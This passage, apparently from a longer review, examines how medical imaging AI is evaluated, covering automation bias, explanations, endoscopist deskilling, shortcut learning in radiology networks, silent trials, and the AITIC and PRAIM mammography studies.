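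Automation bias is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. Anyone who takes advice will sometimes follow bad advice, so that harm must be weighed against the benefit of good advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of X-ray reading, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would help overall if it was right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so it would have to be right more than about 42% of the time to help them. Most tools that reach a trial are more accurate than that, but a patient whose doctor follows a wrong output is still worse off.

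### Whether explanations protect readers

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians are better at rejecting a model's mistakes when they can see why it produced an output. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with AI alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, though 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, but only to 88.5% when heat maps were added. Of the decisions they changed because of the heat maps, 31% were changes for the worse.

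Explanations seem least useful when the model is wrong, which is when clinicians most need them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted half of the AI's wrong diagnoses, and heat maps led to more false diagnoses than any other kind of explanation. This is weak evidence against heat maps in particular, because each physician saw only one wrong diagnosis with each kind of explanation.

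Citations may have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. If exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, citations improve decisions overall only when the model is right in more than about 57% of disagreements. Answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole change.

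These experiments count against relying on explanations to protect patients from an opaque model's mistakes. They do not settle Holm's separate question of whether a patient is owed a reason. Researchers could test how an explanation affects patients by randomising whether it is provided, as they could with any other part of the intervention.

### Who gains from the software

Clinicians' experience affects how they respond to AI, so a trial's result may depend on whom the researchers recruited. Genin and Grote cite a 2020 study in which less experienced dermatologists gained a lot from AI, while experienced ones gained little and tended to make mistakes when they abandoned a diagnosis they had been confident about.

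For CADe, the pattern is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Trainees and less-experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 46.2% of patients when they used CADe and 38.2% when they did not (pooled ratio 1.17, interval 1.07 to 1.29). That is close to the 1.21 in the review of 44 trials. The benefit also did not shrink steadily with experience. The ratio was 1.28 for complete novices, 0.96 for trainees with at most 20 previous colonoscopies, and 1.20 for independent endoscopists who had done fewer than 2,000. The novices' software also gave feedback on how fast they were withdrawing the camera, so its marks may not explain all of their improvement.

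*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before CADe was introduced, while using it, and after it was removed. With CADe, the share of patients in whom the seven inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. For the six experienced endoscopists, it fell from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

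The study did not randomise the order of the phases, and the inexperienced group had on average almost a year more practice by the second phase. But practice alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because after the researchers removed CADe and adjusted for differences between patients, the group's detection was about the same as at the start. CADe seems to have helped these endoscopists while they were using it, with little lasting effect on their skill.

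### Whether endoscopists lose skill

Regular use of AI might also make clinicians worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before its introduction with three months after.

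| Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|
| Before CADe arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After it arrived, on days without it | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After it arrived, on days with it | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, and much else changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal time. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the difference. Detection was lower than before even on days with CADe. A change in workload or patients could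 explain this, but so could endoscopists becoming less careful and the software only partly making up for it.

Other studies have not found a loss of skill, but they could have missed one. Pedersen and colleagues measured detection after endoscopists had stopped using CADe altogether, when any bad habits might have faded. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre that had CADe in half of its rooms, and found no decline in detection in the rooms without it over three years. Endoscopists may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could hide a loss.

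In a 2025 letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel. They think this is harmful only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating.

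The hypothesis matters for trials because one comparing only the last two rows of the table would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points from CADe, even though both rates were lower than the rate before CADe was introduced. Genin and Grote's recommendation that each clinician work both with and without AI would not prevent this misleading result, and might even cause it. Randomising whole hospitals would keep the comparison group unexposed, but that design requires many more clinicians.

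MASAI has the same potential weakness, because the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups. If using Transpara had made them worse at reading without it, the comparison would have made the software look better than it is. They found cancers in the double-reading group at about the usual rate, which is reassuring.

### The algorithm and the care around it

Suppose 100 people have cancer. Algorithm A detects 70 of them, and careful radiologists find 15 of the other 30. Algorithm B detects 90, but its radiologists dismiss 20 of its correct marks and find only 5 of the 10 cancers it missed. The radiologists using A find 85 cancers and those using B find 75, although B is the better algorithm. A good trial result can therefore justify using an algorithm and radiologists together without showing that the algorithm is reliable, because the radiologists may have corrected its errors. A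 poor result need not mean the algorithm is unreliable either, since the radiologists may have dismissed its correct marks.

A defender of the Validation View can reply that patients only ever experience the workflow as a whole. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so Transpara's accuracy without radiologists made no difference to the women in the trial. This is a good answer for a hospital that copies the whole workflow, but not for one that wants the software to clear low-scoring women by itself, because the trial did not test that.

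Staff can also change the workflow without meaning to. Genin and Grote point out that clinicians may be critical of an untested system during a trial, then rely on it too much after a good result. MASAI's radiologists often declined to recall women with the highest scores. If their scepticism contributed to the trial's good result, radiologists who defer to the software because of that result are no longer doing what the trial tested.

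## Laboratory tests for shortcuts, and what trials can reveal

Software can do well in a trial even if it relies on a shortcut, and the way networks learn makes shortcuts likely. Training favours any cue that reduces errors, whether it is a visible tumour or a scanner label that predicts the diagnosis. If the label is easier to detect than the tumour, the network may depend mainly on the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances among the sources of shortcuts.

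### Three early cases

The best-known cases involve older networks, from 2018 to 2020. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested the networks on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Someone could therefore achieve a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80% without looking at the lungs, by calling every Mount Sinai X-ray pneumonia and every NIH X-ray healthy.

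A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospital systems. The metal tokens that technicians had placed in the corner of many images helped, but the network could identify the hospital system from most other parts of the image alone.

That showed that a network could recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia networks did. The researchers therefore built training sets of equal size that differed in how common pneumonia was at each hospital system. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

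| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The imbalance made the networks look better on X-rays from the hospitals where they were trained, and apparently made them worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital an X-ray came from as a clue to whether it showed pneumonia.

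Early COVID-19 models could use an even easier shortcut. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data collected this way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping two images' small left/right markers changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size.

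The third case involved software approved in Europe for recognising melanoma. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without violet surgical ink beside them. The ink raised the number of false alarms among the 107 harmless moles from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the ink out, the number fell to three. The software had probably learned from photographs in which melanomas had ink beside them more often than harmless moles did.

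### How researchers test for shortcuts

The simplest test is to run the model on images from hospitals whose data were not used in training. A drop in accuracy may mean the model relies on a shortcut, but it can have other causes, such as sicker patients or different rules for labelling images. A model can also pass this test while using a shortcut that is present at almost every hospital. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray predicts a collapsed lung.

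Researchers can look for that shortcut by comparing a model's accuracy in patients with and without drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. In their own tests of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and written reports, the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812). But their drain labels were unreliable. Of the five images they inspected closely, three labelled "no drain" contained one.

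A model can perform worse on one subgroup without relying on a shortcut, since that subgroup's images may be harder to read. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that in one dataset, a model's sensitivity was about 6% lower on one of the two standard mammogram views, but found no significant difference between the views in another dataset.

Researchers can also look for the suspected shortcut inside the model. They freeze the network and train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the shortcut from the network's intermediate outputs. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, did this with a network pretrained on mammograms. Although they had processed all the images identically, the probe identified almost perfectly which of three collections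 a mammogram came from (AUC 0.9998).

They also tried to improve a cancer classifier for a Canadian screening programme by adding cancers from the other two collections to its training data. Its AUC on the Canadian mammograms fell from 0.737 to 0.620. A shortcut would explain this, because every training image from the outside collections showed cancer. The added cancers were also more obvious than those in ordinary screening, which may have contributed. The research model was deliberately simple, and the result doesn't show that a commercial product like Transpara has the same problem.

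A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point about scanners, hospitals and demographic traits. To show that the information matters, researchers need to link it to errors. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) does so for ten large networks that developers adapt to various tasks with images of tissue. When the networks misclassified a cancer, they tended to confuse it with another type of cancer from the same medical centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), probes identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of those ten networks. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that technical differences still outweighed biological ones for some images in every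 network it tested on small patches of tissue.

### Changing the image

The most direct test is to alter the image and see whether the output changes. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray while keeping the question the same. One of the five models that took both images and text answered yes whatever the image. Three others did use the image, but about half of the answers they had got right stayed the same when the new X-ray came from a patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. A language model that never received an X-ray scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that did.

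Replacing a whole X-ray changes many things at once. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) erased only the lesion and filled the gap with artificial tissue. Because a model might react to the editing itself, they also made a second version of each image, in which they left the lesion intact and filled in a patch of the same shape elsewhere.

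Nine commercial models still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. The lesions did affect their answers, which changed much more often when the lesion was erased than when the other patch was. None reported a finding on a blank image, so they weren't simply answering yes. They may have been responding to the surroundings, or to traces of the lesion that the editing had missed. Specialists examined 36 of the edited images and agreed that the lesion was gone from 20. The models still reported it on 43% of those 20, so leftover traces that a specialist could see don't explain the result.

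Gurram and colleagues then trained their own model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But when they showed it pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the original model. Developers can therefore train a model to pass a laboratory test without improving its performance on the task the test is meant to measure.

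These edited images, called counterfactual images, show how the same patient might have looked if one thing had been different. Researchers can also use them to discover shortcuts they had not suspected. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network to make X-rays of uninfected people look like those of COVID-19 patients. The network altered the lungs, as it should, but also changed the markers and the brightness of the image borders. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a newer tool for editing chest X-rays to look for shortcuts.

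Researchers can also check the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative COVID-19 X-rays. They could in a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals.

### What heat maps can show

Heat maps can reveal a shortcut if it is in one place and obviously has nothing to do with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues' maps often highlighted the left and right markers, so the team then swapped the markers. Grote agrees that maps are useful for glaring cases like this, but each one covers a single image and doesn't describe the model as a whole.

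A map is less helpful when a shortcut affects the whole image. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading cues in breast MRI scans. One of the two most important was the strength of the scanner's magnet, which alters the whole image. Maps also don't always reflect what the network has learned. Grote describes experiments in which the maps often looked much the same after researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one.

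Even an accurate map of what a model relies on can't show whether an unfamiliar feature is a shortcut. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that a mammography model sometimes relied on areas outside the breast, such as fat in the chest. The paper treats these areas as irrelevant, which is probably right, but researchers would have to study the tissue to rule out an unknown sign of disease.

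DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before they use such models, but their experiments support a weaker conclusion, that hospitals should not accept a high accuracy figure from the developers' own data. Swapping markers and testing at other hospitals exposed the problem without explaining any individual output to a clinician, so a defender of the Validation View could include these tests in validation.

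### A shortcut that passes a trial

In the earlier example, a hospital examines high-risk patients on one particular scanner. Suppose these are patients with a family history of the disease, and the radiologists who read the images don't know about this practice. The scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of each image, so the mark appears on 80% of images from patients with the disease and 10% of images from healthy patients. A network has learned to flag every image with the mark and ignore everything else. A second hospital has the same kind of scanner but sends patients to whichever machine is free, so the mark appears on 30% of images in both groups.

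| Per 1,000 patients, 100 with the disease | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software flags | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Healthy patients whom it flags | 90 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 30% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 47% | 10% |

At the second hospital, a flagged patient is no more likely to have the disease than anyone else, so the software is useless.

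Now suppose researchers run a randomised trial at the first hospital. Without the software, radiologists find 60 of every 100 cases. With it, they take a second look at the images it flags. If the mark is as common among the 40 cases they missed as among the rest, the software flags 32 of those 40. If the second look reveals half of the 32, radiologists find 16 more cases, for a total of 76.

That benefit is real, because the trial assigned patients at random, which makes the comparison fair. If earlier treatment works, longer follow-up would show that patients did better too. But the main result would not reveal that the software will fail at the second hospital. If radiologists there found extra cases by rechecking flagged images, they could have found them by rechecking a random 30% of images instead.

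### A shortcut that a trial exposes

A trial can do better than a laboratory test when the shortcut comes from clinicians. Suppose the mark is instead a circle that a doctor draws when she already suspects the disease. The software is as accurate on stored images as before, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and if doctors everywhere draw such circles, it will look accurate at other hospitals too. But the doctor was already going to investigate the 80 patients it correctly flags. A trial that compared care with and without the software should therefore find about 80 cases in each group, and no gain.

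Something similar may have happened with a widely used American tool for predicting sepsis. The tool calculates a risk score every 20 minutes from a patient's electronic record, including tests and treatments ordered by doctors. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined its scores for 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 for scores from the whole stay and 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded scores from after doctors had begun ordering relevant tests or treatment, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guesswork.

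In *University of Michigan's Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), one of the researchers suspects that the tool's data encode clinicians' suspicions. Records also contain less information early in a stay, which could account for some of the fall. The study was not a trial, so it doesn't establish whether the alerts helped patients, but it gives good reason to expect little benefit. The tool is a regression, so this kind of shortcut is not limited to neural networks.

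A non-inferiority trial could miss the problem. If doctors go on working as before, software that only repeats their suspicions will leave outcomes unchanged, and the trial will be counted as a success. The hospital might then let the software replace the doctor's first look, leaving nobody to draw the circles that the software detects. Only a trial that tested this replacement could reveal the danger.

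### Sites, subgroups and errors

Running a trial at several hospitals makes it more likely that the shortcut will fail at one of them. If a shortcut fails at one hospital in five, a trial at a single randomly chosen hospital has a 20% chance of including one where it fails. With five hospitals the chance is 67%, and with ten it is 89%. The hospitals need to differ in relevant ways, though. MASAI had four screening sites, but they all used one type of mammography machine, so the trial could not reveal a dependence on that type.

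A trial that includes the right hospital can still miss the problem if researchers report only a combined result. Suppose nine hospitals resemble the first one in the example and one resembles the second. Radiologists find 16 extra cases per 100 at each of the nine, and 6 at the tenth, where the second looks are effectively random. The average is still 15. Reporting each hospital separately may not help much either, because with 100 cases per group at the tenth hospital, chance alone could move its result by about 13 cases in either direction.

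A more sensitive check is to look at which patients the software flags. At nine hospitals it flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others, but at the tenth it flags 30% of both groups. That difference is easy to see, so researchers should report the software's accuracy at each site alongside patients' outcomes.

Comparing planned subgroups can expose a shortcut even at a single hospital. Among patients with the disease, the software in the example flags everyone whose image has the mark and no one whose image lacks it. But researchers would make this comparison only if they had thought of the mark. Laboratory tests help by suggesting which features to record before the trial begins.

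Reviewing errors can help reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. At the first hospital, all 90 false alarms have the mark and none of the 20 missed cases do, which someone looking through those images would probably notice. Zech and colleagues had to look at images to discover that one department at Mount Sinai stored its X-rays with black and white reversed. Their network had distinguished that department's X-rays from those of the inpatient wards with 100% accuracy.

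*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes networks that also exploit patterns people can't see in an image. To find these shortcuts, reviewers would need to sort errors by scanner, department and image-processing software, which is possible only if the trial recorded those details. Ratti and Zuchowski observe that people usually detect shortcuts only once a model starts misclassifying images. A trial that keeps its images and records could let researchers find some of them earlier.

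### Whether a stable shortcut matters

Some cues might work everywhere and for years. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If a disease is more common in men, a network could gain accuracy by recognising sex, and tests at other hospitals would not expose the shortcut.

Using a patient's sex or age to make a prediction isn't obviously objectionable. Doctors openly use both to judge risk, and *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore such information can remove a legitimate signal along with a shortcut. A doctor who already knows the patient's age might count it twice if the software has also used it, but a trial's results would include the effect of that mistake. Someone who cares only about average outcomes has no reason to reject an effective tool because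 it relies on a cue that isn't a sign of disease.

A better objection is that a shortcut may fail the patients who most need help. Software that detects collapsed lungs by recognising chest drains is least useful for patients whose collapsed lung is untreated, because they have no drain yet. An average benefit can hide this failure, though a subgroup analysis might reveal it.

Hospitals would also find it hard to know that a shortcut is stable before anyone has identified it. Staff at the first hospital in the example would have no reason to expect trouble when they replaced the scanner. If they knew about the mark, they could check the software again first. They might not even need the software, because they could tell the radiologists which patients had a family history of the disease.

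## Prospective studies without randomisation

Researchers discover many shortcuts only when they test a model on new patients. They can do this without randomising anyone by running a prospective study, which collects data as patients arrive instead of using stored data. These studies differ mainly in how much the AI can affect patients' care.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on live patient data but hides the outputs from the people giving care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, see this as a way to find out whether a tool works locally, and they think such evidence is badly lacking.

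*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of a neural network at a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers had trained the network to predict from ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. On images held back from training, its AUC was 0.90. In late 2020 they ran it on new patients, whose doctors treated them as usual without seeing the predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, because the network labelled every kidney as blocked.

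The new patients were younger, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right, so the team tried giving the network each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but that barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images had been JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team could discover that the network was failing without understanding it, but because nobody could read its features, they had to find the reason by trial and error.

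A silent trial can also reveal a badly chosen threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software silently on 9,266 examinations at 12 London screening sites. They had set the threshold for each of the two screening services using images from about 2016. After two weeks the software was flagging far more women than the radiologists were, so they raised the threshold.

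| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The software was meant to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. Service 1 only just met this target, and service 2 was still more than 5 points over. Yet the software distinguished breasts with cancer from healthy ones as well as it had on the older images, with an AUC of 0.98 in both. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a team that looked only at the AUC would have missed the problem. The error can be much larger. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British programme where the manufacturer's threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3%, which fell to 13.0% after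 local calibration.

Unfortunately, many silent trials concentrate on measures like the AUC. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Most reported technical measures of performance, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that there are no formal guidelines for these trials. McCradden, who worked on the review, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool. That seems reasonable for opaque models, since a silent trial puts patients at little risk and can reveal problems, like the one in Toronto, that nobody could have found from medical knowledge alone.

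But a silent trial can't show whether a tool improves care, because every patient gets ordinary care. In the earlier notation, researchers observe Y₀, the outcome without AI, for everyone and Y₁ for nobody. Even accuracy is hard to measure. If the software flags a woman whom the radiologists clear, she has no further tests, and researchers may have to wait years to learn whether she had cancer. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* acknowledges the same problem in a study of stored images.

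It also does not show how clinicians would respond to the outputs. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes how Google's team examined that separately, in an experiment with past cases. Pairs of readers settled disagreements between the software and the first human reader, and they overruled the software on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged.

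Caruana's pneumonia network would have passed a silent trial too, since doctors would have gone on sending patients with asthma to intensive care.

### Reading each examination both ways

A paired study lets the AI affect care while keeping ordinary care in place. In AITIC, a Spanish trial led by the radiologist Esperanza Elías-Cabot, 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed in two ways in parallel. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, AI software cleared low-risk examinations without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.

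Reading by software alone goes further than MASAI, where at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It would mean relying entirely on an opaque output, because no person would look at the image. Pairing allowed the study to test this without leaving any woman to the software alone, because radiologists also read every examination as usual.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But recalls also rose, by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and non-inferiority was not shown for the recall rate. Allegretto's article gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but wrongly says that non-inferiority was shown.

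The averages combine two kinds of imaging that gave different results. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 1.3 more women per 100. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays, neither rate changed much, but the saving in work was similar. A hospital that uses tomosynthesis might therefore save work without recalling more women, but it might not find more cancers either.

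Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. In a randomised trial, one group may by chance include more women with cancer. In a paired study, both strategies are applied to the same women, so only the cancers found by one strategy and missed by the other affect the difference. The confidence interval implies that there were about 70 of these in AITIC, roughly 50 found only by the AI strategy and 20 only by ordinary reading. If the researchers had instead split the same 31,301 women into two groups and got the same detection rates, the interval would have run from about 12% fewer cancers found with AI to 51% more.

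The paired design that gives this precision also prevents a study from comparing interval cancers. For a fair comparison, every woman whom either strategy picks out must have further tests. Suppose the software clears a woman with a small tumour, but radiologists reading in the ordinary way recall her. She is treated, so nobody learns whether the tumour would have caused a lump within the year or stayed small until her next screen. Both strategies missed the interval cancers that do occur, so those cancers count equally against both.

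That matters for the 20 or so cancers that the AI strategy seems to have missed. Missing them did little harm if most were slow-growing, but if most were aggressive, the extra 50 may not make up for them. A paired study can describe the size and type of these tumours, but only a trial that gives the two strategies to different women can compare the outcomes.

### Letting radiologists decide when to use AI

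*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of AI in routine care that covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose between ordinary viewing software and an AI-supported viewer from the company Vara. If at least one of them used the AI viewer to submit a report, the examination went into the AI group, which had 260,739 women.

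The AI viewer tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they judged an examination unsuspicious but the software classified it as highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted them to look again.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, and the 7.8% increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The researchers did not yet have results on interval cancers.

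The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists didn't choose between viewers at random. They could see the normal tags in their worklists before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because it had a better zoom. The AI group therefore included disproportionately many women who were very unlikely to have cancer, and the effect is visible in the raw figures. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this pattern during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

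| Software's assessment | Cancers per 1,000, AI group | Cancers per 1,000, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13 (20 of 154,891) | 0.23 (25 of 107,164) |
| Not normal | 15.7 (1,659 of 105,848) | 12.5 (1,177 of 93,915) |
| All | 6.4 (1,679 of 260,739) | 6.0 (1,202 of 201,079) |

Across all examinations, detection was only 8% higher with AI, but among those not tagged as normal it was 25% higher.

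Radiologists also differ in skill and in how readily they recall women, so the researchers adjusted for who had read each examination as well as for the tag. They estimated each examination's propensity score, the probability that it would be read with AI given its tag and its readers, and used overlap weighting. Suppose one pair of radiologists uses AI for 80 of every 100 examinations tagged as normal. Each of the 80 gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other 20 a weight of 0.8, so each group has a total weight of 16. Radiologists who always or never use AI get no weight, because they provide no comparison. The result therefore mostly describes radiologists who used AI for some examinations and not others.

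The recall results show most clearly how much depends on this adjustment. The recall rate was 16% higher with AI before the adjustment and 2.5% lower after it. Adjusting for the tags alone would have widened the gap to about 28%, so the reversal must come from adjusting for who read the images. This means that the readers who used AI most were mostly those who recalled more women anyway. That is plausible, but the result then relies heavily on the statistical model.

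The adjustment also can't account for unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer. A radiologist might have opened an examination in the AI viewer, seen something worrying and moved to the other viewer for a closer look. That would have put more cancers in the control group and made AI look less useful than it was. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method with a placebo intervention and found almost no effect (0.8%, interval −9.9% to 11.6%), as they should have. But the interval leaves room for a sizeable bias, and because the placebo was artificial, the test couldn't detect bias from radiologists' unrecorded reasons.

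The care pathway provides better support. Radiologists changed their minds after a safety-net alert in 1,077 examinations, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have noticed some of them. Still, a confounder can't easily explain why a radiologist cleared a woman and then recalled her after seeing a mark. This is the kind of evidence of mechanism that Williamson asks for.

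### Imitating a trial

For such comparisons, epidemiologists use a method called target trial emulation, which Miguel Hernán and James Robins did much to develop. Researchers first describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could enter, what care each group would get, when follow-up would start and what would count as an outcome. They then follow that plan as closely as they can using records of ordinary care, adjusting for the factors that influenced which care each patient got.

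Writing the plan helps expose mistakes about timing. Suppose 1,020 patients arrive at a hospital where doctors can open an AI risk report, and the report is useless. Twenty patients die before anyone has time to open it. Doctors open it for 500 of the remaining 1,000, and 25 patients die in each group of 500. Mortality is 5% among patients whose report was opened and 8.7% among the others (45 of 520, including the 20 early deaths), so the report seems to prevent two deaths in five. In a randomised trial, researchers would have assigned patients on arrival, so the early deaths would have been divided between the groups.

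PRAIM's analysis resembles an emulation of a randomised trial, but its groups depended on which viewer radiologists used to submit their reports, after they had seen the images. In a randomised trial, the groups would have been assigned before the radiologists opened the images.

Researchers can also introduce a tool at different sites on different dates. Suppose detection rises from 6.0 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 at the sites that have started using AI, and from 6.0 to 6.4 over the same months at sites still waiting. The rise at the waiting sites suggests that 0.4 of the increase would have happened anyway, leaving 0.6 attributable to the AI. The Polish study of endoscopists' skills lacked such a comparison. Data from a few centres without CADe could have shown whether detection was falling everywhere as workloads grew.

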